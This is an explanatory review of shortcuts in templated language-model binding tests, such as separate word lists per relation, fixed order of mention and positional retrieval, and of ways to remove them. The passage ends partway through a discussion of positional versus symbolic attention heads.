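# Shortcuts in templated tests of multi-attribute binding, and how to remove them

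## What is a multi-attribute binding task, and what counts as a shortcut?

In research on language models, binding means representing which property belongs to which thing, so that the model can retrieve the right property later. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in people, asking how they recognise a feature as part of one object and not of the object beside it. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives the example that people can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Both scenes contain the same two colours and the same two shapes, so telling them apart requires knowing which colour goes with which shape.

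The same thing happens in text. Swap the cities in "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Lima." and the words stay the same, while the answer to "Where does Ben live?" changes from Lima to Oslo. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, built tests from texts of nearly this form, with two people and two countries. Such pairings exist only in the text at hand, so a model cannot look them up among the facts it learned in training. It has to hold them in its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. (Feng and Steinhardt argue that it does so by attaching matching internal markers, "binding IDs", to a name and its country.)

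### A text as a table

Most descriptions give several facts about each person, so a model has to distinguish not only Ana's city from Ben's, but also the city where Ana lives from the city where she was born. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, write each fact as a triple of entity, relation and attribute. They note that earlier accounts treated binding as one-dimensional, matching each attribute to an entity but leaving out the relation.

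An entity is a person or thing the text describes, an attribute is a value the text gives to an entity, and a relation is the way the attribute belongs to the entity. In "Ana lives in Oslo", the entity is Ana, the attribute is Oslo, and the relation is "lives in". A text with n entities and m relations can be written as a table with n rows and m columns, with one attribute in each cell. An entity group is one row of this table, meaning an entity and its attributes. A binding task is multi-attribute when m is at least two.

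The running example has two versions, each giving three facts about each of three people. Version A begins "Ana lives in Oslo, works as a nurse and plays the flute." Version B begins "Ana was born in Oslo, lives in Lima and works in Cairo." Each version then describes Ben and Cleo in sentences with the same structure.

| Entity | A: lives in | A: works as | A: plays | B: was born in | B: lives in | B: works in |
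|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Oslo | nurse | flute | Oslo | Lima | Cairo |
| Ben | Lima | baker | drums | Quito | Dakar | Rome |
| Cleo | Cairo | pilot | harp | Hanoi | Turin | Perth |

In version A, each relation draws its attributes from its own word list, so the word "flute" is enough to identify the relation as "plays". In version B, all three relations share one list of cities, so you can't tell from the word "Lima" whether somebody was born, lives or works there.

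Published work uses both designs. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) describe two people per text, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. This is Version A with a smaller table. They note that the relation can be identified from the word list an attribute comes from, and their method for reading facts out of a model depends on this. Dai and colleagues use Version B, with three entities and four relations. In one of their texts, Brad "was born in Paris and currently lives in Houston", loves London and dislikes Detroit, and two other men have four cities each.

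Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) use the same layout in *Mixing Mechanisms* and call it a "binding matrix". They call every word that fills a slot an entity and give the person's name its own column, so their tasks with m = 3 have two relations in the sense used here.

### What a question can ask for

"Where does Ben live?" gives an entity and a relation, and the answer is an attribute. Answering it from the table means finding Ben's row and the "lives in" column and reading the cell where they meet.

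Other questions give one attribute of an entity and ask for another, such as "Which instrument does the baker play?" in Version A or "Where does the person born in Quito work?" in Version B. Neither question names Ben, so the answerer has to use the given attribute to find the right row and then read the requested attribute from that row. A question can also give two attributes and ask for the entity, as in "Who works as a baker and plays the drums?"

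Published tests mix these forms. Nine of the ten tasks in Gur-Arieh and colleagues have three words per group, and the question supplies two of them. When the missing word is the person, the question might be "Who filled a cup with beer?" When it is an attribute, the question names the person and the other attribute, as in "What did Mary put in the kitchen?" Dai and colleagues sometimes give an example of the relation instead of naming it. In their text, Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, and the model must work out what relates to Jose as Perm relates to Sean.

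Wrong answers can be classified by their position in the table. Suppose the question on Version B is where Ben lives, so that Dakar is right and the other eight cities are distractors. Quito and Rome are in Ben's row but the wrong column, so choosing either is a same-entity error. Lima and Turin are in the right column but belong to other people, so choosing either is a same-relation error. The remaining four cities are in the wrong row and the wrong column. A table with n rows, m columns and no repeated words allows m − 1 same-entity errors, n − 1 same-relation errors and (n − 1)(m − 1) errors in both row and column.

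### Why researchers use templates

People rarely write sentences like these, so researchers generate them from templates, which are fixed patterns whose slots a program fills with words from short lists. A test built this way is called a templated task.

The main advantage of a templated test is its exact answer key. Feng and colleagues draw the facts at random and then generate the text from them, so the right answer to every question is known in advance. Because the facts are random, general knowledge doesn't help answer the questions. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of binding errors, randomly pairs eight entities with eight tasks in each new trial, so the entity in the question gives no clue to its task.

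Templates also make it easy to write matched pairs, which are two texts that differ in only one fact, and to use single-token answers. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. When every possible answer is one token long, an experimenter can compare the model's scores for all of them at a single point. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend creating matched texts by replacing a word with a similar one of equal token length, because the altered text is then still an ordinary example of the task.

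Artificial tests are also common outside binding. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 40.7% included constructed tasks and 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match.

Requiring every word to be a single token shortens the word lists. Dai and colleagues have 47 names and 51 objects, but only 20 cities and 16 jobs, and each of their job texts needs twelve different jobs, so it uses three quarters of the list. The sentences must also make sense, and few words fit several relations ("flute" can't be where someone lives, for example), so the easy way to write a multi-attribute template is to give each relation its own list. The fixed template then puts each relation at the same point in every sentence, and a question generated from the same template tends to repeat its phrases. Word type, order of mention, recency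 and repeated wording can therefore each reveal the answer.

### Shortcuts and partial solvers

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual account of shortcuts, defining them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network learns the locations. It does well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the shapes move elsewhere. The paper also describes rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

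Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts in terms of what a network learns from its training data. Models usually take a binding test without having been trained on it, so here a shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on a test without the binding the test is meant to measure. A test can contain a shortcut even if a given model doesn't use it. Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish a shortcut opportunity, which is in the data, from the decision rule a network ends up with.

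An available shortcut makes a high score hard to interpret even if no model has been shown to use it, because a score that two different rules could both produce is weak evidence for either of them. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to measure the intended phenomenon and only that phenomenon.

A partial solver is an imagined or programmed answerer that uses only some of the information in the text. Its expected score is the score achievable through the shortcut alone. For example, the task list in *Legible Failures* has 25 action words, so blind guessing from the list would succeed about 4% of the time. But *Legible Failures* reports results against a stricter baseline of 12.5%, or one in eight, which is the expected score of a solver that recognises the eight tasks mentioned in the text but doesn't know whose they are.

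With a table, several partial solvers are possible. Take Version B again, and a question that gives an entity and a relation:

| What the solver uses | Expected score, n × m table | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Only which attributes occur in the text | 1/(n × m) | 1/9 |
| Which attributes are in the right column, but not whose they are | 1/n | 1/3 |
| Which attributes are in the right row, but not under which relation | 1/m | 1/3 |

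A model that scored 40% on Version B would be far above the one-in-nine guesser but barely above the other two solvers. The formulas also show that a longer text is not necessarily harder. With twenty people instead of three, the solver that has only the column drops to 5%, but the solver that has only the row still gets a third of the questions right.

### The necessity test

A test designer can look for shortcuts they haven't thought of by removing or scrambling one piece of information and checking whether the rest still determines the answer. If it does, the test does not measure whether a model uses that piece.

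The idea comes from work on reading comprehension. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) took ten sets of questions and deleted or shuffled the features that a given skill would need. BERT-large, a language model of that period, kept on average 78.5% of its original score when the words within each sentence were shuffled. It kept 89.2% when only the content words were left in the passage. The model is long out of date, but the result still shows that many of the questions it answered correctly did not require grammar.

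The procedure might strip the relation phrases from Version A, leaving "Ana: Oslo, nurse, flute. Ben: Lima, baker, drums. Cleo: Cairo, pilot, harp." The answer to "Which instrument does Ben play?" is still drums, so a perfect score on such questions is not evidence that a model used the word "plays" in the text. Shuffling the instruments among the three people makes the answer unrecoverable, so the question still requires linking Ben to his own attributes.

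In version B, by contrast, a reader can tell where Ben lives from "Ben: Quito, Dakar, Rome" only if they know that the template always puts the birthplace first and the home second. This fixed order has to be removed as well, and the best possible score is then one in three.

Sugawara and colleagues point out that if even one model still answers correctly without a feature, the question did not require it. If a model fails, the feature may be necessary, or the model may have missed another way to the answer. Templated tasks allow a stronger test because the designer knows exactly how the program makes the texts, and so can list every table that fits what is left of a text and count how many give each answer. If every table gives the same answer, the missing piece was unnecessary. Otherwise, if the tables are equally likely, the highest score any solver can expect is the share of tables that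 give the most common answer.

### Interchange interventions

A model may bind every attribute correctly even on a test that doesn't require it, so the necessity test, which only concerns the questions, can't establish what happens inside the model. Finding the information in the model's activations doesn't settle this either, because the model may not use it. Bogdan and Lindsey trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and found that while the model reads about one character, its activations also contain the previous character's traits. The model doesn't use this second copy of the previous character's traits when it answers a plain question about who has which trait.

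To find out what information a model uses, researchers can copy activations from its run on one text into its run on another and check how the answer changes. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Suppose the model reads "Dan lives in Quito. Eve lives in Rome." and the experimenter saves its activations at "Quito". The model then reads "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Lima.", and the experimenter overwrites the activations at "Oslo" with the saved ones. If the model now answers that Ana lives in Quito and Ben still lives in Lima, the saved activations carried the identity of the city, and overwriting the activations at "Oslo" did not break the link to Ana. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern with people and countries in a LLaMA model of about 30 billion parameters.

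An intervention can reveal different parts of a model depending on how the two texts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give examples in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts that select which attribute to recall, in effect the relation. The experiment does not detect parts that handle whatever the two texts have in common, and its result holds only for the kind of text used.

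A negative result can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which the output depends on two components jointly, and copying either one alone changes nothing even though both matter. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which is often right but not in these circuits.

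## What can a model do when each kind of attribute has its own vocabulary?

Version A of the running example has three relations, but a model can answer every question about it as if there were only one. To answer "Which instrument does Ben play?", a model can collect the words that go with Ben (Lima, baker, drums) and pick the only instrument among them. It doesn't have to represent that "plays" links Ben to the drums. If the sentence had ended "and hates the drums", the same two steps would still produce "drums".

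This works because the word alone identifies the relation when the lists don't overlap. The model can then answer questions about a text with m relations as if the text had only one, "goes with". It still has to classify drums as an instrument, but it learned to do that in training, not from the text.

The wording of the question usually helps the model too. "Which instrument" gives the type of word wanted, so the model doesn't need the verb "play" in either the question or the text.

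### What the shortcut earns

Two partial solvers show how much separate vocabularies give away. The group solver knows which attributes belong to each person, as an unordered set, but not under which relations. The type solver knows what type of word the question asks for, but not which words belong to whom. With n people and m relations, their expected scores on questions that name a person and a relation are:

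| Partial solver | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Group solver | 100% | 1/m = 33% |
| Type solver | 1/n = 33% | 1/(n × m) = 11% |

In Version A, Ben's set contains one city, one job and one instrument, so the group solver never has to guess. The type solver can narrow the nine attributes to three instruments. In Version B, all nine attributes are cities, so knowing the type doesn't rule any out, and the group solver does no better than the earlier solver that had only the right row.

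Many templates fall between the two versions. Suppose Ana was born in Oslo, lives in Lima and works as a nurse. The group solver always gets her job right and gets each city right half the time, for an average of 67%. In general, if a test asks about every relation equally often and no attribute appears twice in a text, the group solver scores L/m, where L is the number of separate word lists. This is because when k relations share a list, the solver is right 1/k of the time on each, so each list adds the equivalent of one relation answered correctly every time. Version A has L = m and Version B has L = 1. A model that scored 67% on the mixed template might seem to bind relations fairly well even if it was guessing between the two cities every time.

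A shared list can also fail to help if the question names too many of the entity's attributes. Given "Where does the person born in Quito work?", the group solver can find the set containing Quito, rule out Quito, and guess between Dakar and Rome, which raises its score from 33% to 50%. If the question also named Dakar, only Rome would be left. When a question names k of the entity's m attributes, the group solver scores 1/(m − k), so it scores 100% when the question names all but one, whatever the vocabulary.

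### Word lists in published tasks

Gur-Arieh and colleagues define a task as having "disjoint sets" of words for the different roles. Their music task uses sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano", with separate lists for people, genres and instruments. Their transport task uses sentences such as "Mary drove the taxi to the park", with separate lists for people, vehicles and places. Even their Python task, where the text labels each value with a key such as "name" or "Country", keeps people and countries on separate lists, so the keys are redundant.

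In nine of the ten tasks, the question supplies two of the group's three words, so elimination is enough to answer it. For "What did Mary put in the kitchen?", a solver that has Mary's group can cross off Mary and the kitchen and answer with the remaining word. Putting objects and rooms on one list would not make this question harder. The tenth task places objects in boxes and has only one relation.

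Their claim is instead about how a language model finds the right group when a text contains up to twenty of them. They fit a mathematical model to the language model's answers. For each group, it scores only the word that fills the requested role. The column of the table is therefore fixed and only the row can vary, so the mathematical model can't represent a same-entity error.

Feng and Steinhardt mostly use one relation per text. In their main task, a person "lives in the capital city of" a country. In others, a person "likes eating the" named food, a shape has a colour, or a name comes with a short biography. The questions also name the type of answer ("Which city", "What food", "Which shape", "What occupation"). With a single relation, there is no other relation to confuse it with, and the group solver scores 100%.

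The analysis also covers three terms, with sentences such as "Carol from Italy likes arts." Names, countries and hobbies each have their own list. Each experiment holds one of the three constant, so that both people come from Italy, for example, and the model only has to match two names with two hobbies. LLaMA answered every version correctly. Swapping the internal markers on one side of the pairing reduced accuracy to 3% or less, and swapping them on both sides restored it to at least 99%. This is good evidence that the markers connect the terms, but it isn't evidence about relations, because a hobby can only be something that a person likes.

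Another of their experiments tests more directly whether these markers contain the relation. They took texts about three people and three capitals, erased the markers, and inserted markers estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with markers from the food task and 71% with markers from the coloured shapes, compared with 88% with markers from the capitals task itself and 31% with random directions, which is about chance. So a marker learned from who likes which food mostly works for who lives in which capital, and it probably represents something closer to "goes with" than to any particular relation. None of these texts had two relations to tell apart, so the model didn't need anything more specific, and it may well add more when a text requires it.

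The dataset of Feng and colleagues is a smaller form of Version A. Its template begins "[name0] lives in [country0]. [name1] lives in [country1]." and then states, in the same way, what each person likes to eat and what their occupation is. The lists have 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. The method tries to recover all six facts from a model's activations while it reads such a text, and to express them as logical propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

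The method has three steps. First, four classifiers, one per list, use the activations at each position to detect which word from their list is present, if any. Then, for each country, food or occupation found, the method picks the name whose activations are most similar to that word's within a "binding subspace", a set of 50 directions out of 5,120. Finally, it assigns the relation based on the word's list, so a food gets LikesToEat and an occupation gets WorksAs. The method does not check the activations for either relation.

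On the template texts, the method recovered all six facts exactly 97% of the time. Replacing the binding subspace with a random one reduced this to zero. It also lowered the Jaccard index, the number of facts common to the recovered and true sets divided by the number in either, from 0.99 to 0.33. A solver that found all six words but attached them all to the same person would also score 0.33, because three of its facts would be correct and the two sets together would contain nine. The method's accuracy therefore depends on the grouping step. It doesn't have to work out the relations, because each attribute has its own vocabulary and the word itself shows which relation it belongs to. If all three attributes came from one list, a method with perfect grouping and no information about relations would have to guess among six arrangements for each person. It would recover both people's facts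 exactly once in 36 attempts on average, or about 3% of the time.

Feng and colleagues set out to show that a model can keep an accurate internal record of a text even when it answers wrongly. When they put "Always answer the opposite." in front of the template texts, exact recovery through questions to the model fell from 100% to 7%, while recovery from its activations stayed at 98%. A record of who goes with which words is enough to support that conclusion, but a monitor that has to distinguish a nurse from a former nurse would need more, because the lookup would return WorksAs for both, provided that it recognised the word and matched it to the right name. The paper leaves role-filler binding, which concerns each thing's part in a relation, to later research. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical treatment of how to read a system's attitudes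 from its internals, describes the method as workable in artificial mini-worlds and much more difficult in realistic cases. One difference is that a realistic case would have no fixed link between word list and relation.

More varied sentences don't remove the shortcut, because they don't change which words can fill which role. Feng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite their texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried twelve phrasings for each of two tasks, such as "is stored in" and "ended up in" for the boxes. Both changes test whether a result depends on one sentence pattern.

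The scoring in these papers also hides same-entity errors. When Feng and colleagues question the model directly, they restrict its answers to the appropriate list, so it can't answer a question about a job with a food. Feng and Steinhardt compare only the probabilities of attributes that could fill the same slot.

| Task | Lists for attributes | Relations per entity | Group solver |
|---|---|---|---|
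| Feng and Steinhardt, main tasks | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Feng and Steinhardt, three terms | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Feng and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, nine tasks | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Dai and colleagues, city texts | 1 | 4 | 25% |

None of this is a fault in a study of entity–attribute pairs, but a perfect score on one of the 100% rows does not show that a model keeps several relations apart.

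### Using one list for several relations

Version B fixes this by drawing the words for every relation from the same list and making each word equally likely under every relation. The second condition is as important as the first, because if Oslo were a birthplace in most texts and a workplace in few, a solver could learn to guess "born in" whenever Oslo appeared and beat 1/m without reading the relation.

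World knowledge can produce the same imbalance even when the program draws words evenly. "Designed in" and "manufactured in" both take countries, but a reader may find some countries more plausible for one than for the other. Relations that are close in meaning reduce this problem. For example, Dai and colleagues use "works as" and "serves as" in some of their texts, and any job that suits one phrase also suits the other. But the similarity makes a same-entity error harder to interpret. A model that mixes up a person's two jobs may have failed to bind them, or it may have treated the two phrases as synonyms.

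Invented words avoid world knowledge altogether, because nobody has expectations about whether a person was born in Tovin or works there. But the program has to reassign the invented words to relations in every text. If "Tovin" were always a birthplace, a model that saw several examples in its prompt could learn which words go with which relation, and each relation would again have its own vocabulary.

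Questions that ask for the entity also need values that recur across entities. Even in Version B, the group solver can easily answer "Who was born in Quito?" because only Ben's set contains Quito. If Ana was born in Oslo and lives in Lima, while Ben was born in Lima and lives in Oslo, their sets are identical and the group solver can only guess who was born in Lima. Recurring values do not replace a shared list, though. Feng and Steinhardt's example of three-term binding has two statements about Carol and two about Italy, so one term is not enough to find the right statement, but the hobby words still appear only as hobbies.

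Recent studies apply parts of this control to neighbouring problems. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) generates sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", drawing both subject and object from one list of 77 occupations. A solver that knows only which two people are in the sentence has a one-in-two chance of identifying who sees whom. But the subject always comes first in this template, so word order still reveals the role. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) removes this shortcut by writing each item as four sentences that vary whether the target noun is acting or acted on and whether it comes first or second. It uses several constructions, including actives and passives, so neither the noun nor its position reveals its role.

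*Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks about images containing several objects of the same class, with questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" All the cars take their colours from the same set, so a wrong colour can be traced to the object it came from. This makes the benchmark a strict test of whether a model can tell entities apart. It tests little about relations, because colour is nearly the only attribute involved.

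The cleanest way to measure the effect of separate vocabularies would be to give one model the same table twice, once with a separate list for each relation and once with a shared list, and change nothing else. Comparing existing results is a poor substitute because Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who use separate lists, and Dai and colleagues, who use shared ones, also differ in the models they test, the length of their texts and the form of their questions.

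### Probes that read the word instead of the relation

The same confound affects probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. A probe that predicts the relation from the activations at each attribute in Version A will probably be right nearly every time. A lookup table that maps "nurse" to "works as" and "flute" to "plays" would do as well, so a probe that decodes "occupation" may only be recognising fourteen words.

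Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about a word's relation remains once the word is known. It is zero in Version A and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in Version B, where three relations are equally likely. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) makes a comparable separation for a vision model, DINOv2. The objects in its test images have an entropy of 39.9 bits and their features only 7.0, so a probe that recovered every feature but none of the pairings would leave at least 32.9 bits unexplained. The paper reports its probes' results as error reduction, (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline). If the baseline for Version A is the lookup table, the denominator is zero, because the table leaves no errors for a probe to reduce.

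A common check is to train the probe on half of each word list and test it on the other half, so that memorising words doesn't help. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimates binding markers from half of the entities and tests them on the other half. Feng and colleagues split their names and countries in the same way when looking for the binding subspace. Their word classifiers can't be tested like this, because each one stores a separate direction for every word on its list and has none for a new word. This is acceptable for classifiers meant to identify words.

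Testing a probe on held-out words ensures that it can't succeed by memorising words, but it can still rely on word type. A probe trained on "nurse" and "baker" with the label "works as" will probably classify "pilot" correctly, because the activations at "pilot" reflect that it is a job. They would also reflect this in a sentence about disliking pilots.

Another check is to train the probe on random labels, but the result depends on how the experimenter assigns them. If each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, the probe falls to chance because it has nothing to learn. The gap between chance and its accuracy on the real labels doesn't show that the probe found the relation, since a lookup table from words to labels would produce the same gap. A more useful control gives each word one fixed random label, so that "nurse" is always 1 and "flute" always 2. A probe that does as well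 on these labels as on the real ones could be relying on word identity alone. Equal performance is likely when there are few words. The attribute lists of Feng and colleagues contain 71 words, and a linear classifier working in 5,120 dimensions can usually fit any labelling of 71 points.

*A Bag of Concepts?* and Dai and colleagues both use random subspaces as a control. This tests whether any subspace with the same number of dimensions would have done as well, so a subspace that encodes word identity would still pass.

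Sometimes the confound is that a word has appeared. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies texts in which objects move between seven boxes, and it probes both for where an object is and for whether it has been mentioned. It also warns that accuracy can overestimate how well the probes work if they all answer "not present". With three objects in every box, 18 of the 21 objects are absent from any given box, so a probe that always gave that answer would be right 86% of the time.

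A shared list prevents the probe from relying on word identity or word type, because the same word occurs under different relations. The probe has to label "Lima" as a birthplace in one text and a home in another, so the word itself doesn't help. But if the template always puts the birthplace first, the probe can still get every label right from the word's position in the sentence.

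## What can a model infer from a fixed order of mention?

A shared word list doesn't change the fixed order in Version B, so the answer to "Where does Ben live?" is still the second city mentioned after Ben's name.

### Three regularities and what they earn

The rule "take the second city after the name" is the group solver plus the order of the words in the group, which raises its score on Version B from 33% to 100%. If the program shuffles the three facts independently for each person, Ben's home is equally likely to come first, second or third, and the rule's score falls back to 1/m, or 33%.

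A partial shuffle removes only part of the shortcut. If the program uses only the original order and its reverse, the home is always in the middle, so the rule always gets it right. The rule gets the birthplace and the workplace right half the time, for an average of 67%. Choosing one random order per text and using it for everybody in that text also leaves a shortcut, because a solver could read the relation phrases in Ana's sentence and then count cities in Ben's.

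Order can also reveal the answer when a text mentions the same people twice. Suppose Version B comes as two lists, "Ana was born in Oslo. Ben was born in Quito. Cleo was born in Hanoi." and then "Ana works in Cairo. Ben works in Rome. Cleo works in Perth." If the question is where the person born in Quito works, a model can ignore the names and pick the city in the same position in the other list. Quito and Rome are both second, so the answer is Rome. This rule scores 100%. Shuffling the second list independently reduces its score to 1/n for n people, because each person has a 1/n chance of being in the same position in both lists. Forbidding matching positions would be a mistake, because a model could then rule out one of the three cities and guess between the other two, scoring 50%.

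Finally, the answer may always come last in its group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that Feng and Steinhardt, among others, asked only about the last item in each group, in texts with two or three groups. If every question on Version B were about a workplace, a model could score 100% by taking the last city in the person's sentence. Shuffling the facts wouldn't remove this shortcut if the program always put the fact needed for the answer at the end.

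| What the template keeps fixed | Rule that replaces binding | Score while fixed | Score once it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of relations in each group | Take the k-th city after the name | 100% | 1/m = 33% |
| Order of people in two lists | Match the k-th city in one list to the k-th in the other | 100% | 1/n = 33% |
| Answer's place at the end of its group | Take the last city in the group | 100% | 1/m = 33% |

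### A model that matched pairs by their place in a list

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) studied a model that got perfect scores by using position. They trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch on texts made of two lists, one giving coloured shapes and the other assigning an item to each shape. For example, a text might read "red triangle, blue circle, green star", then "circle: item 7, triangle: item 4, star: item 9". If the question is "blue", the answer is item 7.

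The shape is the entity here, and its colour and item are the attributes. Each has its own vocabulary, so the task tests whether a model can connect the two lists but doesn't test whether it can tell relations apart.

Training started with two objects in a fixed layout. Later stages used two to eight objects and shuffled the pairs within each list to stop the model from memorising positions. With eight objects, matching the k-th colour to the k-th item would therefore be right only one time in eight. The model reached perfect accuracy on texts of up to eight objects, so it wasn't using that rule.

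It did much worse on longer lists. With 9 to 32 objects, its accuracy averaged 37.2%, still well above the 5% to 6% expected from guessing among the listed items.

To find out how the model retrieved its answers, Buzeta and colleagues used the intervention method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which pairs texts so that retrieval by position and retrieval by content give different answers. In all four training runs, the text-only model retrieved by position. Further experiments traced the steps, which on the example above would be:

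1. At "blue" in the question, the model finds "blue" in the first list and copies its place, pair two.
2. At "circle" in the second list, it finds "circle" in the first list and also copies its place, pair two. Item 7 then copies this from "circle".
3. At the answer, the model looks for the item marked with the same place as the question, and finds item 7.

The model never records that the circle is blue. In one run, blocking information flow from the colours in the first list to their shapes did not reduce accuracy, while blocking it from those colours to the question reduced accuracy by 84 percentage points. A probe on a shape's activations recovered its colour at most 4% of the time.

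These steps work however the lists are shuffled, because the model looks up each shape's place and doesn't rely on the lists having the same order. But the steps need a distinct marker for every place, and training never required one for a ninth pair. Buzeta and colleagues call this a positional shortcut. It is less obvious than "take the second city", because a shared place does link the circle to blue as long as the model can distinguish the places.

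### What training on images changed

Buzeta and colleagues then continued training with pictures in place of the first list, still with at most eight objects. An image encoder, a separate network already trained to process pictures, turned each picture into a series of vectors for the transformer to read. They next trained the transformer on a mixture of 20% image tasks and 80% text tasks, and finally on more text with the full vocabulary.

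Average accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and the interventions showed that the model now retrieved by content. In one version of the new procedure, the model adds the colour blue to "circle" in the first list, copies it to "circle" in the second list, and copies it from there to item 7. It then answers with the item marked "blue", wherever that item stands. Preventing colour information from reaching the shapes had not lowered the text-only model's accuracy, but it now lowered accuracy by 88 points in one run. A probe could recover the colour from the shape about 95% of the time.

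The proposed explanation is that training favours matching by colour or shape because position is unreliable in images. In the text, a colour and its shape are always next to each other at a specific place in the list. In an image, a red triangle can appear anywhere, and encoders tend to represent it in much the same way wherever it is, so a rule based on position does not work.

Buzeta and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't isolate it. They define the image context as a sequence of pictures, one per object, so the order of the objects may still have been available. It could also matter that a picture of a red triangle presents colour and shape together, whereas the text has a separate token for each. The later conference abstract of *Seeing to Generalize* broadens the explanation to include "other encoder-level inductive biases", meaning other tendencies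 built into the image encoder.

Four random seeds and three encoders gave twelve image-trained runs. One failed to train properly and was left out, and the other eleven all switched to retrieval by content. Some used colour to connect the lists and others used shape, depending on the seed and the encoder.

### Could longer texts explain the improvement?

One of the encoders produces 196 vectors per picture, and each vector takes up a position, so training on images exposed the transformer to much higher position numbers than the short texts had. The transformer might have done better on long lists simply because it had already seen high position numbers.

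Buzeta and colleagues tested this by inserting 100 noise tokens after each pair in the first list. The model couldn't read these tokens, but they pushed the later pairs to higher positions. The four models compare as follows on the longer lists:

| Training | Average accuracy | Standard error | Main way of retrieving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 | Position |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 | Mostly position |
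| Text and images | 69.5% | 3.3 | Content |
| Text and images, with noise tokens | 83.6% | 2.1 | Content |

Their reply to the rival explanation is that noise tokens alone did not match the 32-point gain from images. But noise tokens produced 20 points of that gain, so exposure to higher positions probably matters a good deal. The remaining 12-point difference is only about 1.6 times its combined standard error, which is suggestive at best. The comparison between the two models with noise tokens is stronger evidence, with a difference of 26 points, or more than three standard errors.

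The noise tokens also separate a pair's token position from its place in the order of mention. In the paper's format, a text with 32 objects is 163 tokens long, while eight pairs with 100 noise tokens between consecutive pairs cover more than 700 positions. The noise-trained model had never been trained on more than eight pairs, and it averaged only 57.5% even though its training had covered every token position in the test.

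The 69.5% model's earlier training makes it harder to credit its result to the images alone. According to the paper's appendix, the image-trained models started from the noise-trained model, so the 69.5% model had already benefited from noise tokens. Before seeing any images, it had also practised a simpler text task, naming the shape that goes with a colour and the colour that goes with a shape. This task directly rewards linking colour to shape, and none of the four models in the table practised it without also training on images. A model trained on the text task but not on images would show how much the images contributed.

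None of this affects the most important result for test design. The text-only model scored perfectly on every list length it had trained on, and those scores gave no sign that its procedure would fail on longer lists.

### The same comparison in released models

Buzeta and colleagues began with a puzzling gap between released models. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process images, scored 76.0%, while the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. The paper's graph of the two-list task shows lower averages, 63.5% and 48.2%, but a similar gap.

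In that task, one list pairs each person with a food they like and another pairs each person with the city where they live, with up to 400 statements in each list. The model must say where the person who likes a certain food lives. In the paper's printed example, the people appear in the same order in both lists, so a model can answer correctly by matching the second food to the second city, without using the names. With only the list of people and cities, the two models scored 99.2% and 99.0%, so this easier test showed almost no difference between them.

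The interventions gave a ratio of content-based to position-based retrieval of 1.82 for Qwen3 and 2.46 for its vision version. This fits the explanation from the small transformer, but the older models fit it less well. The ratio rose more from Qwen2 to Qwen2-VL (0.12) than from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-VL (0.06), yet accuracy on the two-list task rose by only 0.2 points between the first pair and by 5.4 points between the second. All three text-only models had ratios above one, so none of them relied on position as heavily as the small transformer did.

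A later workshop abstract of *Seeing to Generalize* reports the same shift in a fourth model family, InternLM 3. But these comparisons are between finished models, so the vision models may differ from the text-only ones in other parts of their training, and any of those differences could improve retrieval.

### Longer lists as a test for positional rules

The small transformer's failure on long lists suggests a general test in which a model is asked about more entities than it saw in training. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, explain why relying on position should fail sooner than relying on content. They compare two tasks. In the number task, a number at the end of the text specifies how many places the model must go back. In the letter task, a letter identifies which earlier pair the model must find.

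A transformer decides where to read by giving each earlier position a score. Urrutia and colleagues define "discrepancy" as the largest gap between the highest and second-highest scores on texts of a given length. If the gap is zero, the model can't distinguish the right position from the runner-up. They construct one simple mechanism for each task and derive upper limits on the gap at length n:

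- Finding a place by number: the smaller of 1 − cos θ and 2π²/n².
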